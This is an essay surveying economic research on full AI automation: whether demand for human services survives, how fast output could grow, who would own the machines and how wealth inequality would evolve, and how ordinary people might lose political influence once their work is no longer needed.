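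The objection that seems hardest to answer is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of people's spending, because people now buy cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola can limit its supply to keep the price up, but the original drink's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as new drinks arrived. Advanced AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

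The analogy's weakness is that most of these products replaced something people valued for what it did. Trammell concedes that people pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and that perhaps no amount of money could create an artificial footballer fans prefer to Lionel Messi. But a few stars with enormous incomes could sustain the labour share by themselves, while everyone else's wages became a negligible part of the economy.

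### Imas's case for human services

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, describes a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. Imas thinks these jobs, rather than performers, are the right example of work that people would still do under full automation. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. A doctor might leave all the paperwork and diagnosis to AI and still have a job, because patients want a person to give them the news.

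Imas mainly argues that people want different things as they get richer. As farming became more productive, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on food, and farm employment fell from about 40% of the workforce in 1900 to under 2%. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) models such shifts using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. Imas cites its estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of these shifts and changes in relative prices explain the rest. Imas expects that if AI makes people richer, they will spend more on services provided by humans, as rich households do today.

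That history fits Imas's prediction, but it would look much the same if customers had never cared about the human touch. Schools and hospitals employed more people because no machine could teach or nurse. Trammell raises a related objection in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, yet whole societies that are now hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on performers. The purchases of today's billionaires may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy once AI has invented new products. Imas replies in the essay that artisans lost out when most households could barely afford the cheaper factory goods, and that demand could return to human work once such goods cost very little.

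The two are closer than they first appear, because Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. These sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, but that figure counts all their workers, whether or not customers would pay extra for a human. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to identify the jobs where they would.

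The experimental evidence on whether buyers prefer human work is mixed. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and found that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but an AI-generated print by only 21%. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no preference for human work in a market for computer games. In the first of their three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for a game that an AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one designed by a person working with an AI. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also sold for less than the AI's. Across the studies, telling buyers who had designed a game did not significantly change the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

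This result is a problem for the idea that people prefer human work in general, but playing a game for a minute is very different from being cared for by a nurse or taught by a teacher. An AI also wrote the code for every game, so none was purely human-made. The result is strongest as evidence against human-intrinsic demand for goods that buyers receive through a screen.

If human services do survive, average pay could be a misleading guide to how workers are doing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models jobs as bundles of tasks. A person keeps a job as long as one of its tasks still needs a human, like Imas's doctor. As automation nears completion, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain, while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. If a hundred jobs that pay 1 each become twenty that pay 1.5 each, average pay rises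 by 50% but total labour income falls by 70%.

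## How fast output could grow

In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls towards zero only as fast as compute multiplies, so the timing depends on growth. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways AI could speed up growth, each of which reinforces the other. Machines could replace people in production, so that machines build more machines, or in research, so that machines design better ones.

### Machines that build machines

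With the workshop's hammers, saving soon stops helping. Output is 2KL/(K + L), so ten workers can never make more than 20 tables a day, however many hammers the owners buy. Robots that need no workers remove this limit. Output then approaches Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is what a unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a fraction s of output, next year's capital is

K + sAK = (1 + sA)K

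so capital and output both grow at the rate sA, as Trammell and Korinek derive, even if technology stands still. Economists call this an AK model. If a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, growth is sA − d.

Suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Yearly output per unit of capital, A | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 3% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 35% |

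The first row uses roughly the present US ratio of output to capital, which is the starting point in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Growth of 3% would not be unusual. Self-reproducing capital grows fast only if machine workers are cheap relative to what they produce, so Erdil and Besiroglu's result depends heavily on their estimate of $15,000 per machine worker.

If technology also raises A, growth keeps accelerating. The number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would keep accelerating even if people saved less as they got richer, unless their willingness to postpone consumption collapsed.

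Natural resources are a more serious limit. If a fixed share of income goes to land and minerals, the economy settles at a steady growth rate:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − capital share)

With a capital share of one third and technology growing by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace all labour and natural resources take 5% of income, the capital share is 95% and output grows by 20% a year. Hanson's 45% comes from the same effect of a high capital share, combined with falling computer prices. Trammell and Korinek don't expect limited resources to stop growth soon, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers.

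Machines might also be able to build machines before they can replace people in making consumer goods. If capital grows by 15% a year and has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows by 5% a year and labour keeps two thirds of the income from those goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

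### Machines that do research

Over the long run, technology grows by some multiple, r, of the growth in research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts r at about one third, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If people do all the research and their number grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.33%. (It has grown faster than that partly because a rising share of people work in research, which can't continue forever.)

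If machines do the research, effort grows as fast as capital. While production still needs people, capital grows at the rate of technology, g, plus the rate of population, n. So

g = r(g + n), which gives g = rn / (1 − r)

With r at one third and n at 1%, technology grows by 0.5% a year. Automating research alone therefore raises long-run growth by half, but from a low base.

The transition could be much faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now. This computing capacity has been doubling every ten months, and after four more doublings it could run 160 million virtual researchers. Together with the 10 million human ones, they would make research effort 17 times what it is today. With r at one third,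 technology would eventually be about 2.6 times as advanced as it would have been without them.

The result changes completely if r is above 1. The equation then has no positive solution, and growth is explosive: it accelerates until, on paper, output becomes infinite on a finite date. In reality, something the equation leaves out would intervene first. Trammell and Korinek report several reasons why r could be higher for machines:

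- The average ability of human researchers has fallen as more people entered research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Without this dilution, one estimate of r is three fifths.
- Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, which would make r about 5 if chip research gained nothing from other industries.
- The computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than that implies. This puts r above 1 for software.

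The last two figures are probably too high for the whole economy, because they credit progress to one group of researchers when other industries, bigger computers and more data also helped. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding researchers can't shorten that wait. Profit may be another limit, because an innovator earns money only until somebody else produces something better. If innovations came too quickly, nobody would fund the next one.

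### Combining production and research

When machines do both jobs, better technology produces more output, more output pays for more machine researchers, and they improve technology further. Output grows by 1/(1 − capital share) for each 1% of technology growth, and research effort grows with output. Growth becomes explosive if

r / (1 − capital share) > 1

With r at one third, the capital share has to exceed two thirds. At the traditional capital share of about one third, the left side of the condition is only 0.5. If machines do all the work and natural resources take 5% of income, the left side is 6.7, and any r above 0.05 is enough. Whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore matters a great deal while construction sites and hospitals still need human workers, even if AI does most research by then, but much less once production needs no people.

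### The slowest input

The sums so far assume that machines can do everything in at least one part of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens if some tasks remain with people. Their production function, with an elasticity of one half, is the one used earlier for the workshop with many tasks. If machines can do 90% of the tasks and ten people do the rest, output is

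Y = 1 / (0.81/K + 0.01/10)

| Machines, K | Tables a day |
| --- | --- |
| 90 | 100 |
| 900 | 526 |
| 9,000 | 917 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 |

Even if the automated tasks cost nothing, the workshop can't make more than 1,000 tables a day. Growth then depends on how fast people improve at the tenth of the tasks they still do. The economist William Baumol described the same pattern in the 1960s, in which industries whose productivity grows slowly, such as live entertainment, take up a growing share of total spending.

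The ceiling of 1,000 tables is still a hundred times the 10 tables that ten people would make without machines, an increase equivalent to more than two centuries of growth at 2% a year. If machines could do 99% of the tasks instead of 90%, the ceiling would be 100,000 tables. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of one half, automating 90% of tasks would raise output at most 27-fold, rather than 100-fold.

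These gains also require people to move into the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if everyone stays put:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks machines take over and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so doing all of its work infinitely well would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is one half. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and more than threefold if σ is 0.75. The answer depends heavily on a number that economists have had to estimate from past technologies.

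Choosing what to work on may remain a human task. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert.

The need to check results could also limit growth. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini and colleagues contrast the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, with the cost of verifying the work, which rises if mistakes take a long time to show up or if the experts who could spot them are scarce. Chatbots and image generators caught on early partly because users can judge the output at a glance, but nobody can judge a month of an agent's work that quickly.

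Unlike Jones and Tonetti's bottlenecks, checking is a step that firms can skip. A firm can sell software that nobody has reviewed, though it couldn't sell a table without legs. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect that firms short of human checkers will mostly deploy unverified work, building up hidden risks, rather than slow down. Measured output could grow quickly for a while, even though some of it would be worth less than it seemed.

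### Several decades or six years

Jones and Tonetti put these bottlenecks into a full model of growth, in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened if no further tasks had been automated after 1950.

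They then simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people are 13% richer in 2060 than on the old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

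In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which machines do all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years. Their model includes feedback from technology to research and from output to research funding. They also find that growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

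Jones and Tonetti, like Davidson and colleagues, allow for both bottlenecks and feedback, but the two teams differ over how quickly machines take over research tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from the historical pace, at which machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year (4% in the computer industry). In their model, research uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so a hospital task that machines can't do holds back software research too. Davidson and colleagues treat software as a separate field and assume that software research is fully automated from the start.

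An approximation in Jones and Tonetti's paper shows how much this matters. The strength of the feedback is about

(0.5% + 1.43 × yearly automation rate) / 3%

and growth can become explosive if this exceeds 1. The tipping point is an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, barely above their historical figure, although an economy just past it would take a very long time to explode.

The historical figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The six-year result assumes that software research is fully automated, and doesn't estimate how long it will take to automate the last few human tasks in that research.

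### What the growth record shows

Growth has accelerated before. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each. The em scenario's monthly doubling is based on these three periods. According to *The Great Cycle Rule*, on Overcoming Bias, each transition took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

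Hanson's forecasts from this record have varied widely. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online message, said that within 50 years the economy might start doubling every one month to four years. The abstract of the growth paper suggests a doubling time of days within a century. The 2001 paper on machine intelligence gave a doubling time of one to two years, with a median date of around 2025, which has now passed. The missed date counts only a little against the method, since a median leaves half the probability for later dates, but the spread in the forecasts is a bigger problem.

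The data are also poor. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had written a technical paper on the question, conceded that with data this bad, sophisticated statistics may add little to a verbal debate.

Growth could plausibly accelerate through a feedback loop described by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the past, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, from about 1880, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Machine researchers would restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more of them and they would produce more ideas.

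In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that, across countries and periods, productivity rises by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage. If it rises by 2 points a year, growth is 2% when productivity is 100 and 1% when it reaches 200. Percentage growth would therefore slow unless something new happened. Their evidence comes from economies in which people did the research, so we can infer little from it about growth if machines did the research.

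The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking economic data for signs of an approaching takeoff. His 2021 paper found few, Trammell and Korinek report. Capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not rising, the share of information technology in the capital stock was not rising rapidly, and capital's share of income had risen only modestly. Updating the tests to 2025 did not change the conclusion. Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but that is a single quarter, and spending on AI construction contributed to the growth.

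If the acceleration starts in research, these tests might give almost no warning, because AI companies could improve their models for some time before the rest of the economy produced much more. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Interviewees at the leading AI companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were.

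The companies' own reports are mixed. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which suggests that human work remained a bottleneck. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

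METR reported in the same month that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in its earlier work, which Trammell and Korinek had cited. This is strong evidence that machines are taking over more of the work in AI research. It doesn't show how much faster the research goes as a result, since people may still do the slowest parts.

### Who pays for the machines

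In the AK model, growth is proportional to the saving rate, and automation can change how much people save. Edhan and Hellman describe 2012 work in which Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff show that displacing workers can reduce investment. Suppose young people save a quarter of their wages for retirement and retired people spend everything they own. If machines cut total wages from 100 to 80, saving falls from 25 to 20. The next generation starts with a fifth less capital, which can lower its wages too.

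The outcome depends on who owns the capital. In the example, the retired owners save nothing. In practice, as Trammell and Korinek note, people who live mainly on capital income save a larger fraction of their income than people who live on wages. A shift of income from workers to owners could then raise total saving and speed up growth.

Edhan and Hellman define the point at which workers' saving is no longer needed, which they call breakaway. It occurs when

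saving from capital and machine workers ≥ the investment needed to continue automating

The right side includes replacing worn-out machines, maintaining the AI that helps human workers, and automating further tasks. Suppose owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10%, and machine workers then take over more tasks.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 95 |
| Income from ordinary capital | 40 | 38 |
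| Income from machine workers | 15 | 28.5 |
| Wages | 45 | 28.5 |
| Owners' saving | 22 | 26.6 |
| Investment needed | 25 | 26 |

Before the change, owners can't cover the 25 alone, and automation continues only because workers save another 4.5. Afterwards, owners can pay for automation themselves, although output has fallen. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that a shift of income towards machines can make automation self-financing even while making the economy less productive.

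Breakaway can therefore occur while people still do many tasks, and an almost fully automated economy may still depend on workers' savings. Breakaway can also be temporary, because owners' saving has to keep up with the cost of automating more tasks. In the model's simplest version, the cost of automating another 1% of all tasks is inversely proportional to the share people still do, so it is five times as high when people do 10% of tasks as when they do 50%. The model assumes fixed saving rates, but a shortage of saving would normally raise interest rates, which might persuade owners to save more.

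More productive machines may also fail to raise output if one firm controls them. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy with a single firm that faces no competition for customers or workers. If its workers and machines together make 100 units and it pays 40 in wages, the owners keep 60. Once the machines can make 65 units on their own, the firm earns more by dismissing all its workers, and output falls by 35%.

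In Barkan's simulation, employment falls to zero by the time the machines are about a fifth more productive than they were when the firm started replacing people. If the machines keep improving, output eventually recovers and passes its old level. The model fixes the stock of capital and assumes that workers own none of it, and Barkan doesn't present it as a description of a real economy.

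## Who owns the machines

Hanson found that human incomes can rise rapidly while wages collapse, as long as humans keep a constant fraction of capital. Humanity as a whole could meet that condition while most people own almost nothing. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to leave nearly everything in the hands of the people who are richest when machines replace labour, or their heirs, unless governments redistribute heavily.

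Trammell and Patel's essay builds on the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it and its returns fell as it accumulated, but will probably be right once robots need no workers.

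Piketty believed that capital already substituted easily for labour. His evidence was that Britain and France had less capital in the mid-20th century than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped too. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour weren't the scarce input.

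### Where the capital share might stop

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. People add to capital only while its return covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year they want in exchange for delaying consumption. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because next year's model makes it obsolete. For the capital share to reach 100%, the return would then have to stay above about 33% however much capital accumulated. If it fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80%.

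The workshop's formula for robots unlike workers, ¼(√K + √L)², shows how this works if output is per year and K is measured in units of output. One more unit of capital adds

¼(1 + √(L/K))

which falls towards 25% as capital accumulates. If investors need 33%, they stop when the capital share is 0.25/0.33, or 76%. If capital wears out at only 5% a year, they need 8%. The return never falls that low, so the capital share approaches 100%.

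Obsolescence supports Albrecht's argument less than it seems to. A chip loses value because next year's chip does the same work for less money, so the same savings then buy more machine work. In Hanson's model, investors require a return of about 42% a year on computers for this reason, yet labor's share of income still vanishes, though machine workers in that model are perfect substitutes for people.

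### From unequal wealth to unequal incomes

A rising capital share matters because people own very different amounts of capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that everyone has one brain, whereas a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Doubling it gives the average gap between two randomly chosen people, as a fraction of the mean. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for yearly income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (assets minus debts). On average, then, two random Americans' incomes differ by 84% of mean income, and their wealth differs by 150% of mean wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they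 own.

If everyone earns the same return, and the people with the most capital also have the highest wages, then

income Gini = labour share × wage Gini + capital share × wealth Gini

With a capital share of 40%, a wage Gini of 0.20 reproduces the US figure of 0.42 (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.75). At the 76% capital share in the example above, the income Gini would be 0.62, almost equal to the highest national figure on record, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. At 100%, it would be 0.75. So even if Albrecht is right about where the capital share stops rising, most of the increase in inequality would still happen.

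This calculation holds the distribution of wealth fixed, as Growiec and colleagues do in their baseline. It also treats all capital alike, which Trammell and Patel think is too optimistic. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own home. A cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and the land under it isn't worth much by itself, since the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The capital that should become more productive belongs to companies, and its ownership is far more concentrated. The last column of the table shows what each group would receive per person if all income came from public stocks as Americans held them in 2023.

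| US households, by wealth | Share of public stocks | Income per person, if the average is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 54% | 5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 433 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2 |

These holdings have a Gini coefficient of about 0.9, even ignoring differences within each group. Their distribution has barely changed since. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the poorest half's share at 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

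The top 1% of US households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the largest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking it in 1989, CBS News reports. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) puts the US Gini coefficient for wealth at 0.77, the sixth highest of 56 markets. Average wealth per adult is $696,277, but the median is $68,998, according to Fortune (2026).

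### Two families

If everyone faced the same taxes, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would stop growing after full automation. Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini might settle at 0.95. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge similarly argues that if everybody has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the distribution stops changing. Scott Alexander summarises and questions this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

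The wealth gap keeps widening if the rich earn more on their capital. If one family starts with $1 million and earns 7% a year, another starts with $100,000 and earns 5%, and both reinvest everything, the first family goes from 10 times as rich as the second to about 18 times as rich after 30 years.

| Year | Richer family | Poorer family | Ratio | Ratio if each also saves $20,000 a year from wages |
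| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.0m | $0.10m | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | $5.4m | $0.34m | 16 | 5 |
| 50 | $29.5m | $1.15m | 26 | 7 |
| 100 | $868m | $13.2m | 66 | 17 |

The poorer family gets much richer but falls further behind. Saving from wages reverses this for decades, until wages are small compared with income from capital. If both families earned 7% but the poorer one spent two of those percentage points, the table would be almost the same, so a difference in saving matters as much as a difference in returns.

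*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) explains ownership by saving alone. In its basic model, capitalists save and workers spend everything they earn. Automation eventually raises real wages, but that can take generations, and meanwhile the owners collect most of the gains.

Piketty's best-known formula, r > g, means that the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. He explains in Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016) that this isn't a problem in itself, because it also holds in models where everyone owns an equal share of the capital. But a larger gap between r and g amplifies inequality from other sources, such as luck in earnings.

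The two families' returns also differ for a hundred years, which is a strong assumption. A spiral lasts only if something keeps the same fortunes earning more. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives households different returns but lets 8% of any advantage fade each year, in line with household data. A two-point advantage then shrinks to one point in about eight years, and in total makes a family only about 28% richer than it would have been without it. The model's wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, partly because wage earners keep buying shares and people with little wealth replace those who die.

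Trammell and Patel's main reason is that much of each year's growth comes from small companies that expand quickly while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. More and more of a company's value also lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, so small investors offer less for its shares than large investors who can investigate. Successful founders now create new fortunes that displace old ones, but this would end once machines that somebody owns replace human entrepreneurs.

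AI might instead make it cheaper to assess companies and pool small savings. Ordinary investors also already own part of some private firms through public companies such as Microsoft, which holds a stake in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel concede that the gap in returns could narrow but doubt that it will disappear.

Differing attitudes to risk would also make families' wealth diverge over time. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% each year. It gains 5% on average, but a family that invests all its wealth every year typically loses a fifth of it every two years, since 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A family that invests a sixth of its wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains 0.8% every two years. This fraction follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if saving rates and opportunities are equal, people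 who invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run.

### Inheritance in place of wages

Young people today save part of their wages and own some capital by the time they retire, so each generation can catch up with the last. Without wages, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents own per child and what fraction of it they pass on. Parents could no longer make up for a small inheritance with a good education, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

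Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. They also expect charitable foundations to own a growing share of the economy. US foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If capital earned 30% a year, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by about 25% a year.

Large families have broken up many fortunes. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a tycoon with four children who each have four of their own, which leaves every grandchild with a sixteenth. High returns weaken this effect. At 7% a year, a fortune grows more than sevenfold in thirty years, so each of four children could inherit nearly twice what their parents started with. Each child's share of the world's wealth would still be smaller than the parents' if everyone else's capital grew as fast. Alexander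 doubts that dividing fortunes among heirs will equalise wealth much, because some of the rich will have few children.

He thinks the largest gap may be between generations. If capital grew a thousandfold in the first year after full automation, someone who invested $25,000 at the start would have $25 million a year later. People born afterwards would have missed that year's growth, whoever their parents were.

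### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of underused labour and could import the equipment to put it to work. One more hammer adds 1.28 tables a day in a workshop with ten workers and two hammers, but 0.12 in one with ten workers and thirty hammers, so investors have a reason to send hammers to the poorer workshop. A robot that needs no workers adds half a table a day in either, which removes that reason. Trammell and Patel conclude, following Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that with such robots catch-up growth would end and countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

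This applies only once machines can do physical work too. Until then, workers in poor countries may gain from doing what AI can't. Afterwards, robot factories could operate in poor countries too, but their income would go to whoever owned them. Growiec and colleagues note that whether the owner is a foreigner or an autonomous AI makes no difference to a country's population.

Wossnig simulates a country such as the United Kingdom that uses AI owned abroad. The foreign owner collects a licence fee of about an eighth of output and invests in the country, and foreigners eventually own about 70% of the country's capital. If the fee rises to a quarter of output or more as automation advances, they end up owning almost all of it. A poorer country would be in a weaker position because it would start with less capital of its own.

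Natural resources might help a few countries. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of global income goes to the owners of natural resources, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world, including about half in South Africa. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that new technology has often made poorer regions more dependent on richer ones instead of starting local growth.

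### Would people stay the owners?

The inequality argument assumes that people own the capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share of it to fall to roughly zero, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital that no index fund covers, and AI systems would be the first to identify which were worth buying.

If the law lets AI systems own property, they could also come to own most capital by saving more than people do. Suppose capital earns 40% a year and people spend a quarter of what their capital earns. AI systems that start with 1% of all capital and reinvest everything would own half of it after 62 years.

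Existing property rights might not survive. A share in a company is worth something only while courts and governments enforce it, and revolutions have cancelled such claims under much milder strains than full automation. The owners would also hold most of what anyone might want to take. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers it fairly likely that voters would tax away the largest fortunes once the economy no longer needed their owners. Trammell and Patel don't claim that today's property rights will last. Their essay works out what follows if they do, so doubts about whether they will don't undermine its argument. Trammell and Patel themselves want a progressive tax on capital.

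### Shares and absolute incomes

A small share of a vast economy could still provide a high income. Someone who now earns half the average income and later lives on the average stockholding of the poorest half would then receive 2% of the average income at that time. That person would break even once output per person had grown 25-fold. This would take a little over seven years at Hanson's growth rate of 45%, but more than a century at 3%.

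Growth does not help people who start with no capital, and 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. People without capital would need transfers, but these could be small relative to the economy. When output per person is 25 times today's level, 4% of it would give everyone today's average income.

That income would buy plenty of whatever machines can make, but not a larger share of things in fixed supply, such as land near the sea. People also tend to compare their wealth with other people's, according to the chief economist at UBS, and a transfer of 4% would leave those comparisons almost unchanged. Those who depended on the transfer would need the government to remain willing to pay it.

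## Human influence when human work is not needed

Governments have practical reasons to care what their citizens want, because citizens do the work that brings in tax revenue, serve in the army and the police, and mostly obey the law voluntarily. Firms have to offer pay and conditions that workers will accept. Machines could take over nearly all of this work, and several economists and AI researchers argue that ordinary people would then lose influence along with their jobs, even if nobody intended this.

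### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson trace democracy to a choice that ruling elites face. If they share power, voters will take some of their wealth, but if they refuse, they risk strikes and revolts. In a farming society the elite's wealth is land, which a new government can easily divide up, so the elite has much to fear from voters. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gain from schools that train their workers. Refusing to share power also becomes more dangerous as an economy industrialises, because workers in cities can organise, mass armies give ordinary people weapons, and a stoppage in one industry holds up others.

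In simplified form, the elite shares power if

what voters would take < expected loss from revolt + loss from strikes

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate this reasoning, and are percentages of the elite's income.

| Elite's main asset | What voters would take | Expected loss from revolt | Loss from strikes | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land | 50 | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
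| Factories | 20 | 20 | 30 | Share power |
| Machine workers | 50 | 2 | 0 | Refuse |

The last row follows Garfinkel's 2021 argument, which Trammell and Patel set out to answer. Once machines do the work, nobody can usefully strike or refuse to be a soldier, and automated police could stop a revolt early. Voters who live on welfare payments may also demand more redistribution, while owners no longer gain anything from paying for schools. Garfinkel adds that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. He thinks democracy probably won't last, though he doesn't put much trust in any theory of why it spread. Acemoglu and Robinson's account leaves out culture and can't explain many historical cases on its own.

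The result in the last row also depends on how much voters ask for. After 25-fold growth, they might settle for 4% of output, enough to pay everyone today's average income. A purely selfish elite would still refuse, since refusing costs it only 2. With a little goodwill or a slightly higher risk of revolt, an elite would accept. But voters who hold real power may want much more than 4%, and an elite may not trust them to stop at that share.

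Workers' political influence may have been weakening before AI. Boston Review's *The deep structure of democratic crisis* argues that labour unions supported the pro-democracy coalition of the industrial age, and that the move to a post-industrial economy has fragmented that coalition.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument to the economy and culture as well as to states. People control these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

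A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers to do it, and they may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd. Robots would remove that obstacle. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems draft and interpret laws, those laws could become too complex for people to use unaided. Ideologies that badly damaged their own communities tended to die out with those communities, but this protection weakens if AI systems can keep an ideology going without human followers.

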